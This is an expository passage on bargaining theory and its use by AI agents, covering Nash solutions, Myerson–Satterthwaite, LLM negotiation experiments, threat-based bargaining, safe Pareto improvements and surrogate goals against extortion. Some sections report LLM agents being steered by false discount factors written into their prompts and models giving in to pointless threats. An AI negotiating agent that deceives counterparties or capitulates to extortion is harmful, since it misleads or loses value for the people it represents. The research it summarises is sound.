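With delivery, Ana and Ben have $75 to share. The Nash solution gives each $37.50 if both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average winnings. Suppose instead that Ben is risk-averse and likes a sure $18.75 as much as a coin toss for the whole $75. His utility could then be the square root of his gain, because a quarter of the money gives him half the utility. If *b* is Ben's gain in dollars, the Nash solution maximises √*b* × (75 − *b*). This peaks at *b* = 25, so Ben pays $160 instead of $147.50.

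He loses out because, starting from an even split, giving Ana 1 per cent of his money raises her utility by 1 per cent and lowers his by only about half a per cent, which increases the product of their utilities.

Kıbrıs credits the general result to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981), who showed that under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ben would pay about $156. The result holds when the outcome of each agreement is certain. If the parties are bargaining over something risky, the more risk-averse party can sometimes get a better deal.

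The Nash solution tends to give a more risk-averse bargainer a worse deal. This is plausible as a prediction, since someone who dreads losing a deal will tend to concede more. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown. The result is harder to defend as a standard for an arbiter. People with little money often can't afford to gamble, so a marketplace that measured everyone's risk aversion accurately and then applied the Nash solution would tend to give them worse prices.

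They also have a reason not to let the marketplace measure it. Suppose the software asks Ana and Ben about their attitudes to risk, and each can claim to be either risk-neutral or risk-averse in the way just described. The table shows the price the software would set.

| | Ben claims to be risk-neutral | Ben claims to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims to be risk-neutral | $147.50 | $160 |
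| Ana claims to be risk-averse | $135 | $147.50 |

Whatever Ana says, Ben saves $12.50 by claiming to be risk-neutral, and Ana gains the same amount by doing likewise. Kıbrıs works through a similar table for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows more generally that, under the Nash solution, each party's best report is the least risk-averse one the rules allow, whatever the other party reports. When the parties are dividing a single good such as money, these reports lead to an equal split.

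In this case lying does little harm. It even removes the penalty for being cautious, although the designer could have reached the same equal split without asking any questions. With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want, and the best report can depend on what the other side says. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that under a class of rules including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, such lying can lead to essentially the division that two people with equal budgets would reach by buying the goods at market prices. That is a respectable outcome, but others are possible.

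These results assume that the machine already knows what there is to share. If Ben can also lie about his limit, the damage is greater. Suppose, ignoring delivery, that the software sets the price halfway between the two limits. Ben can cut the price from $130 to $120 by giving his limit as $140 instead of $160. But if Ana also says she needs $145, the software finds no price that suits both and the sale falls through.

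### Why some good deals have to fail

A cleverer procedure might remove the reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no procedure can do so without giving up some good deals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One seller owns a single object that can't be divided, and there is one buyer.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent.
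- Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both people are risk-neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them however much they pay or receive.
- Both can refuse to take part once they know their own value, and nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

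The theorem covers every form of haggling, including a long chat between two AI agents. To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben haggle under some set of rules, and that each uses the best strategy against the other's. A broker could ask each of them in confidence for their true value, work out what they would have done, and carry out the result. If Ana could gain by lying to the broker, she could also have gained by changing her strategy in the original haggling, but her strategy was already the best against Ben's. This argument, called the revelation principle, means that anyone looking for the best procedure only needs to consider those in which people report their values and have no reason to lie.

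Getting people to report their preferences honestly costs money. Suppose an object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer. If the buyer's payment depends on the value they report, they have a reason to understate that value. One solution is to charge the buyer 0.3, the lowest value they could have reported and still got the object. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive 0.8. Each of them then gains 0.5, but the sale creates only 0.5 in total, so somebody else has to provide the other 0.5. Other payment schemes divide the money differently, but Myerson and Satterthwaite show that none of them can avoid a shortfall on average.

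In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no worthwhile sale as zero. The average subsidy needed to achieve this would equal that entire gain.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This can be achieved by a simple game in which the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12, so they trade only when *b* − *s* is at least 1/4.

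Suppose Ana's and Ben's limits could each be anywhere from $0 to $200. If Ana's limit is $100 and Ben's is $160, she asks for $116.67 and he offers $123.33, so they trade at $120. If Ben's limit were $140, he would offer $110 and there would be no sale, although both could have gained from one.

*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the best procedure's average gain as 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. The procedure loses a larger share of the worthwhile sales, 7/16, but these would have created the least value.

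In other cases, more of the possible gains from trade can be lost. The preprint *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the gains, and that for some distributions of values it can capture no more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share lay between about 32 and 74 per cent. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves the same one-half guarantee for a broader class of markets.

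A designer can sometimes avoid the theorem's conclusion by changing one of its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. They also point to earlier procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, but in which some people would expect to lose once they know their own value. A marketplace could use one of these if its members signed up before they knew what they would be trading and couldn't back out later.

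In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same to a person and found that fully efficient trade then becomes possible in some cases. In a later version of the paper, they show that enough risk aversion can make it possible. Risk aversion, which cost Ben money under the Nash solution, can therefore help the sale happen.

### Language models with private information

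Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models bargain when one side knows something the other doesn't. In their supply chain, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller starts out thinking each is equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, accompanied by messages, for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing if they don't agree.

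Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with no human participants. In the main experiment, each model played both sides in 2,160 negotiations that varied the level of demand, who went first and how patient each side was. In the prompts, Liang and Xu gave the agents the profit formulas and both discount factors, and told them to reject any deal that would lose them money.

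The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is best given its beliefs, and each side updates its beliefs based on the other's offers. The table compares this benchmark with the models, grouped by how capable they were relative to other models from the same company.

| | Agreements | Share of possible profit | Share after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Loss-making deals |
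|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 66.2% | 2.98 | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 1.25 | – |

The models found good deals but took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium, and the delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. The sellers' opening offers were part of the reason. In equilibrium, only a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's first offer, and a low-demand buyer reveals itself by making a counter-offer. The models' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, which was almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand and suited neither.

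Nearly all the loss-making deals involved two older models that do not reason before answering. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, made deals that lost money for one side 36 per cent of the time. Liang and Xu expect such figures to go out of date as companies replace their models. They recommend that any firm using a weaker model have separate software check whether each deal is profitable.

These agreement rates are not evidence against Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. A profitable deal always existed in this experiment, and both agents knew it, so the theorem did not require any deal to fail. A harder test would hide both sides' limits and include cases in which no worthwhile deal exists.

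The experiment found a new version of the incentive to misreport. An agent's owner can write any discount factor into its prompt, however patient the owner is. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for their owner if the prompt gave it as 0.9. Both agents were given the false figure and treated it as true. For buyers, the best setting varied from model to model, and some buyers did better by appearing less patient than they were.

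### Asking, watching and asking again

Asking works best when the person has no reason to lie. Ben can safely tell his own agent what he would pay, as long as it doesn't pass the figure on to Ana. The main drawback is then the time it takes him. Questions about gambles are tedious, and many people find them strange. Project Swap, an experiment described later, tested how well an agent could learn a person's tastes from a short chat.

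A marketplace that serves both buyers and sellers has to give them a reason to be honest about what a good is worth to them. The simplest way is to announce a price and let each side accept or refuse, so that nobody gains by pretending or has to guess what the other side will do. In the standard example, where the buyer's and seller's values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 captures 75 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about 9 percentage points less than the best procedure. Kang and Vondrák show that if both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its mean always captures at least half of the possible gains. The designer needs to know only that mean, whereas the best procedure depends on the whole distribution and on traders having correct beliefs about each other. Liu and colleagues note that fixed prices, or random choices among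 them, are the only procedures that make honesty the best choice whatever the other side does, without a subsidy and without making anyone trade at a loss.

A machine can also infer preferences from behaviour, without asking people questions. If it learns both values accurately, the information is no longer private and the theorem no longer applies. But people who know they are being observed will change what they do. If lingering over a listing raises the price, buyers will learn not to linger. Their browsing is then part of the negotiation, and the revelation principle applies to it as it does to what they say. Data from before people had a reason to pretend avoids this problem, but it may be out of date, and its owners may not have agreed to this use. Accurate inference can also be unfair to one side. If Ben's agent works out that Ana would accept $100, it can offer her $101 and keep nearly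 all the gains for Ben. Behaviour also cannot show whether one person's gain matters more than another's.

The third option is to ask again, either by repeating a question or by making another offer. A refusal is informative because the delay it causes makes any later deal worth less, but good deals lose value as well as bad ones. Liang and Xu's estimate of this loss, 21 to 34 per cent, comes from discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round, and they describe it as a stress test. The true loss may be close to zero between two programs, but it is much higher when a person has to answer every offer or a manager has to approve it. A designer can limit the number of rounds, but some negotiations will then end before the two sides find a deal that suits both.

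## What happens if no agreement is reached, and who gains from it

In the service contract example, both sides had a fallback of 0. Suppose the firm's fallback rises to 2.5 because another customer is waiting to take the first one's place. The contracts on offer stay the same, but the firm now measures its gains from 2.5, so the Nash product is *u*(*v* − 2.5). On the line *v* = 4 − *u*/6 this equals *u*(1.5 − *u*/6), which is largest at *u* = 4.5. The Nash solution therefore moves from (6, 3) to (4.5, 3.25), a lottery that gives the middle contract with probability 3/4 and the firm's favourite with probability 1/4.

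| Rule | Firm's fallback is 0 | Firm's fallback is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (4.5, 3.25) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (3.83, 3.36) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (1.29, 3.79) |
| Utilitarian | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

Under the egalitarian rule, which sounds the kindest to a weak party, the customer loses more than 60 per cent of the original gain, because the rule equalises the parties' gains over their fallbacks rather than their final outcomes. The utilitarian rule still picks the customer's favourite contract, which the firm would now refuse.

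How much the 2.5 should count depends on when the firm can get it. The Nash calculation is right if the talks could collapse at any moment and leave the firm with the other customer. If the firm can switch whenever it likes, its threat to switch may not be credible. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the firm would get about 3 if both sides were very patient, so it would not leave for 2.5, and the customer could ignore the threat. Software that uses every outside offer as the fallback in the Nash calculation can therefore give the firm more than it would get by bargaining.

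### Who sets the fallback

If two parties can pay each other and have a total of *T* to share, the Nash solution gives the first party (*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the parties' fallbacks. The first party therefore gains 50 cents from each dollar added to its own fallback or taken off the other party's.

What each side gets without an agreement matters a good deal when the owner of a negotiating machine also runs the service the other person depends on. Suppose a photographer keeps her work with an online firm whose software negotiates the yearly renewal. Renewing creates $100 of value for the two to share, and the firm's fallback is 0. The software uses a symmetric rule, which gives each side its fallback plus half of what renewing adds to their combined fallbacks. If she could move to a rival and keep $40 of the value, she gets $70. If the firm removes the tool for exporting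 her files, so that moving is worth nothing to her, she gets $50. If it can also lock her out of the files, which would cost her $60, she gets $20. The firm's share rises each time, although the rule is the same and the service is no better.

The user's fallback gets worse even if the firm doesn't plan it, as her files pile up in the service and she forgets how to manage without it. For the symmetric rule to mean anything, the designer also has to protect her fallback, for example by guaranteeing her the right to export her files, or by having the software use the fallback she had when she signed up.

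### Choosing threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose the fallback. Each party first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement. They tell each other their threats and then state their demands. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. A good threat produces a fallback that helps the party making it get a better deal, even if carrying out the threat would be unpleasant for that party.

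When the parties can pay each other money, the formula above implies that the first party wants to make *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible and the second wants to make it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even if both have a lot to gain from cooperating. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a minimax value, an average amount that one side can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding.

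*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) defines the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. It splits each pair of payoffs into their average, which both players share, and half their difference, which one player gains and the other loses. The coco value is the best available average plus the minimax value of the half-differences. Kalai and Kalai published a fuller account in 2013.

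Here is a case in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Bottom | (5, −1) | (2, 0) |

The players' average payoffs are 4 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row, so the best joint result is 4 each. Half the difference between their payoffs (row player's minus column player's) is 0 and −1 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. The row player does better with the bottom row whatever the column player does, and the column player then chooses the right column, so the minimax value is 1. The coco value is therefore (4 + 1, 4 − 1), or (5, 3). The players choose top and left, which gives them 4 each, and the column player pays the row player 1. Nash's model gives the same result, because the threats lead to (2, 0) and the row player receives (8 + 2 − 0)/2 =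 5.

In this game the threats are also what the players would do if they couldn't make agreements, but an example from Kalai and Kalai shows that this isn't always so. Two hot-dog sellers, a man and a woman, each go to the airport or the beach every day, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Demand is 80 hot dogs a day at the airport. At the beach it is 155 on sunny days, which are one in ten, and 30 on cloudy days. He makes 20 cents on each hot dog and has a perfect weather forecast, while she makes $2 and has no forecast. Without an agreement, he goes to the beach only when it is sunny and she always goes to the airport, so he averages $10.30 a day and she averages $88. If he told her the forecast and left her the busier place, they would average $182 a day between them.

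He can threaten to stay at the airport on sunny days too, which would cut his takings from $31 to $8 and hers from $160 to $80. The minimax value of half the difference between his takings and hers is −$36, so the coco value gives him 91 − 36 = $55 and gives her $127. They can achieve this by splitting each day's takings equally and then having him pay her $36. Since he gets half of whatever they make, he has no reason to lie about the weather. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the arrangement relies on both sellers being able to check afterwards what they earned.

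The coco value avoids the choice between bargaining rules. Kalai and Kalai note that when the parties can pay each other one for one, the threat versions of the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all agree with it. But it rewards the power to do harm. If locking the photographer out would cost the firm $10 in lost reputation, the threat is still worth making, because it would cost her six times as much. She gets $25, less than the $40 she could have had by leaving while she still had her files. In some games, a player's coco value is even lower than her equilibrium payoff without an agreement. One of the value's axioms is that a player can never gain by losing an option, so a firm that expects its negotiations to follow the coco value never benefits from giving up the ability to lock people out.

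### Learning the coco value

The examples so far are single decisions. *Coco-Q* (2013), by Eric Sodomka, Elizabeth Hilliard, Michael Littman and Amy Greenwald, extends the coco value to stochastic games, in which the players' moves determine both their payoffs and the situation they face next. The algorithm is a version of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each move is worth in the long run. It estimates what every pair of moves is worth to both players in each situation. It then treats the estimates for a situation as a payoff table like the one above, and uses the table's coco value as the worth of reaching that situation.

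Sodomka and his colleagues proved that these estimates converge and compared the resulting strategies with those of earlier multi-agent algorithms in a set of small games. Learners that look for a Nash equilibrium at every step can settle on different ones, whereas the coco value is always unique. However, the players must be able to make binding agreements and pay each other. S#, an algorithm described in the next section, instead uses threats of punishment to keep a partner cooperating. The games were simulations, so they didn't test whether people would accept the payments.

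A later method, Coco-S, handles more than two players. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) defines each player's payment in each situation as the difference between the value assigned to that player and what the player can expect to earn by cooperating. The payments in each situation add up to zero, although they balance only on average when chance affects what happens next. People could then see what they were paying for at each step, instead of being charged once at the end.

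### Is a better threat a reason to get more?

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed using bargaining theory to settle moral questions in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring rooms with thin walls. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather both played than neither, while Luke would rather neither played than both. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they can't agree, and Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew more of the evenings.

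John Rawls rejected this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that sharing things out according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thought this result was clearly wrong, because Matthew's tolerance of noise gives him no claim to more evenings. The objection is stronger in the photographer's case, because the firm was partly responsible for the photographer's weak position. Being able to afford a better negotiating agent is the same kind of advantage.

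One defence of fallbacks is that an arbiter can't make people stay. If a marketplace ignores a seller's better offer elsewhere, the seller will take that offer, and the buyer whom the marketplace was meant to protect gets nothing. This is a good argument for leaving each party at least as well off as its fallback, but it doesn't justify all that the bargaining solutions give. In the service contract, the firm with a fallback of 2.5 still gains from (6, 3), so the arbiter could propose (6, 3) without giving the firm a reason to leave. Moving from (6, 3) to (4.5, 3.25) needs some other defence.

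The reply is also weaker for threats than for real alternatives. A firm with another customer will leave because it gains by leaving. A firm that threatens to lock the photographer out would lose $10 by doing it, so it has a reason to carry out the threat only if it has committed itself in advance or wants a reputation for keeping its word. An arbiter can count what each party could get by walking away and leave out the harm it could do to the other. But the arbiter then needs a way to refuse or punish those threats, because otherwise the firm can make them outside the marketplace.

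### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

If the two sides can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to agree to make failure less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who hand a negotiation to representatives, either human or software. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves none of the people they represent worse off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions, so nobody has to estimate how likely conflict is or who would have won.

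In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. Each country can demand the desert or not, with or without an army. Having an army is always better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both have one, and if both demand the desert they go to war. Both countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war.

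| What the commissions would have done | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only the first demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only the second demands | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither demands | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The commissions see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. A country that would have won the desert still wins it, and the only change is that the countries no longer go to war. If each commission demands the desert one time in four, as in the symmetric equilibrium, this prevents a war one time in 16 and raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

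The instruction to treat a clash as a disaster makes the proposal acceptable to both countries. Without it, demanding would always be the best move, so both commissions would demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win the desert and get 2 would therefore have refused to sign.

The improvement rests on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and the presence of such an option doesn't affect their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling's work on focal points is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since people do respond to names. The instructions also have to be binding and visible to the other side, and each must apply only if the other side has given a matching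 one. Otherwise one country could disarm its commission and find that the other had sent an army. This is hard to arrange with human representatives, but might be easier with software whose code both sides can read. However, readable code may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

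### Threats against something nobody cares about

One-sided versions are possible too. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal by telling it to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing. This protects Bob from the harm of the adverts, but his agent still gives in to extortion as often as before. Anyone who shares Rawls's objection will therefore think the main injustice remains.

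Oesterheld and colleagues believe theirs were the first experiments in this area. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested whether a language model would give in equally often to both. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One trained the model on examples in which it answers both kinds of threat alike. The other used three separate prompts to spot a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't mention the surrogate goal, so the model answering it can't reason that burning money is harmless.

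The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the trained model.

These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy setting in which the models could only give in or refuse and faced no real opponent. With a real opponent, Bob would benefit only if his rival believed that the agent cares about burnt money and bothered to change the threat. The models were also old. One of them, GPT-3.5, declined to rewrite so many threats that only 55 scenarios were usable for the three-step method. Some models also gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers changed the prompts.

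### Agreements that outsiders can check

It is hard to prove what a representative cares about, especially when it is a person or a committee. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises about behaviour, which a court or a trading partner can check afterwards. In one version, the parties play a "token game" by writing their moves on paper and revealing them together. They have promised in advance what they will do in the real world after each result, and the moves have no other effect.

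The follow-up paper *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets them promise payments. Its example is a game of Chicken in which both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so by default the second player never concedes. In the token game, every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. A crash becomes −2 each, both swerving becomes 4 each, and (5, 1), where only the second player swerves, becomes (5, 3). To produce (5, 3), the second player concedes and the first pays back 3 of the 8. Both players are at least as well off in every case, and because the payoffs keep the same pattern, they have no reason to play differently. This only works if a crash remains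 a bad outcome, so the players still suffer some of the harm.

The 2026 paper also describes how an outsider could cover some of that remaining loss. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the payoffs add up to −18 if there is a crash and 6 otherwise. The players promise never to crash in reality, and they sell a certificate before playing the token game. If both choose "dare" in that game, they pay the certificate's holder 24, the difference between the two totals. A buyer who expects a double dare one time in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for the certificate, and the players keep that money whatever happens. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the players must not learn the price before they play, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a double dare is.

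To see how often such schemes are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced improvements considerably more often than the earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. However, random payoffs may not resemble those in real disputes, and the paper assumes that players can pay each other unlimited amounts.

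The idea can also help a designer who sets the rules for other people and has no stake in the result. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) looks for cases where one set of rules is certain to produce a better outcome than another, even if nobody can predict how people will play under either.

### Why the parties might still refuse

There is often more than one safe improvement, and the parties may prefer different ones. Choosing between them is a new bargaining problem, and if the parties can't agree, they play the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this second problem harder, because payments can move the gains from one side to the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes and will usually gain from it.

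A scheme that makes conflict less damaging could also encourage greedier demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent that would have asked for 50 per cent of something might ask for 60 if it knew that a clash would do little damage. The other side, expecting this, would do better to refuse the scheme. One proposed condition is that an agent's demands must be the same whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter one is that they must also be the same as if the agent had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An agent that always asks for 60 per cent because it counts on the scheme meets the first condition but not the second, and researchers disagree about whether the second is needed.

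*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a different construction, in which programs first make their usual demands and move to a better outcome only if those demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that each side would choose to join such a scheme under certain assumptions. These include that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. If two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before seeing the other's commitment, it may be too late to add a scheme that would have prevented the conflict.

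## Keeping agreements in repeated games between people and machines

A warehouse robot and a human worker who share a narrow aisle could agree to let each other pass, but no court or marketplace would hold them to it. Neither can make the binding promises that safe Pareto improvements require. However, they will meet again tomorrow, and each can then respond to how the other behaved today.

### How repetition replaces enforcement

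Suppose each side chooses, in each shift, either to be considerate or to barge through. If both are considerate, each gets 3 points. If only one barges, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both barge, each gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single shift a side gets more points by barging, whatever the other side does.

Suppose each side is considerate until the other barges, and then barges for ever. If another shift follows each one with probability *p*, a side that stays considerate can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A side that barges now gets 5 points for this shift and 1 for every later shift, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Staying considerate is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more, so the threat of losing the other's cooperation can then enforce the agreement in place of Nash's umpire.

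The threat works only if nobody knows which shift will be the last. If both sides know that it is shift 50, they have nothing to lose by barging during that shift. Nothing they do in shift 49 can then affect shift 50, so they barge during shift 49 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier shift. Experimenters often keep the number of rounds secret for this reason.

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the aisle, this is 1. The theorem states that if both players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than its security level is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

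Some of these many outcomes are unfair. For example, the robot could barge in every second shift and punish the worker if the worker was ever inconsiderate. The robot would average 4 points and the worker 1.5. A patient worker would put up with this, because the alternative is a permanent fight worth 1 point.

Repetition therefore solves the enforcement problem but doesn't determine which win-win agreement to choose. A bargaining solution can select one, with the security levels as the fallback. The Nash product is 2 × 2 = 4 when both sides are considerate and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 under the robot's unfair plan. No feasible pair of payoffs has a larger product than (3, 3), so the Nash solution is for both sides to be considerate.

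### Computing the threats

A designer still has to turn this into a strategy that a machine can follow. In 2005, the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played once was a well-known open problem. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) showed that the repeated version is easier. Its algorithm finds an equilibrium for two players who care about their long-run average payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the game.

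The computer uses the folk theorem to construct its strategy. It calculates each player's security level and the moves that hold the player to that level. It then looks for a cycle of joint moves that gives each player an average payoff above their security level. The resulting strategy needs only a few internal states. It follows the cycle, switches to the punishing moves if the other player departs from it, and later returns to the cycle.

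*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) extends the method to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face next. Its algorithm is designed to approximate the egalitarian solution, with gains measured from the players' security levels, so a designer has to choose a common unit for a worker's convenience and a robot's score.

Equilibria are harder to find in larger groups. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that with three players even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game is intractable to compute, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, replied that the problem is tractable if the players are computers with limited running time and a memory, and if public-key encryption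 is possible.

With a human partner, the partner's behaviour is a bigger worry than computing time. An equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the other player follows the same equilibrium. The worker in the aisle has never seen the robot's program and may expect a different arrangement.

### Contracts between learning agents

When all the players are programs, a designer can instead supply the missing contract. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents propose contracts that transfer reward between agents depending on what they do. The transfers add up to zero, and any agent can veto the contract. After signing, an agent can still make any move, but the contract changes the reward for that move.

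Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector and the cooperator now get −1.5 each, while the other two outcomes stay the same because any payments cancel. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Both players have reason to sign, because without the contract they would end up with −2 each instead of −1.

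In Cleanup, another of their test games, several agents beside a river earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. One agent can offer to transfer reward to another for each polluted square it cleans. An earlier method let agents give each other gifts, but optional gifts can't change which outcomes are equilibria, because an agent that has already benefited has no reason to give one.

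Christoffersen and his colleagues proved that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and the agents can observe everything, every equilibrium without empty threats achieves the highest possible total reward. This is the utilitarian outcome, and the contract provides the side payments. They also proved that the agent that proposes the contract gets all the gain, while the others end up as well off as they would have been without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the proposer could demand 1 point for signing, which would give it 0 and leave the other player with −2, the same as under mutual defection. They acknowledge that this is unfair in many settings, though it doesn't matter in a fleet of robots with one owner.

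They also tested the idea in simulations with two, four and eight agents. They report that agents trained with a method designed for contracts earned total rewards close to, or higher than, those of a single controller that had the same amount of training and chose every agent's moves.

None of this transfers easily to a human partner. In the simulations, an agent cannot break a contract because the software that runs the game edits the rewards, but nobody can edit the worker's rewards that way. The warehouse could pay or fine the worker, but it would need sensors that record who barged and a way for the worker to dispute the record.

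### S++ and S#: switching between strategies

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied the harder case in which a machine has to establish cooperation with a person within a few dozen rounds, without a binding agreement. They started from S++, an algorithm Crandall had published in 2014. It has a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and learns which one to follow.

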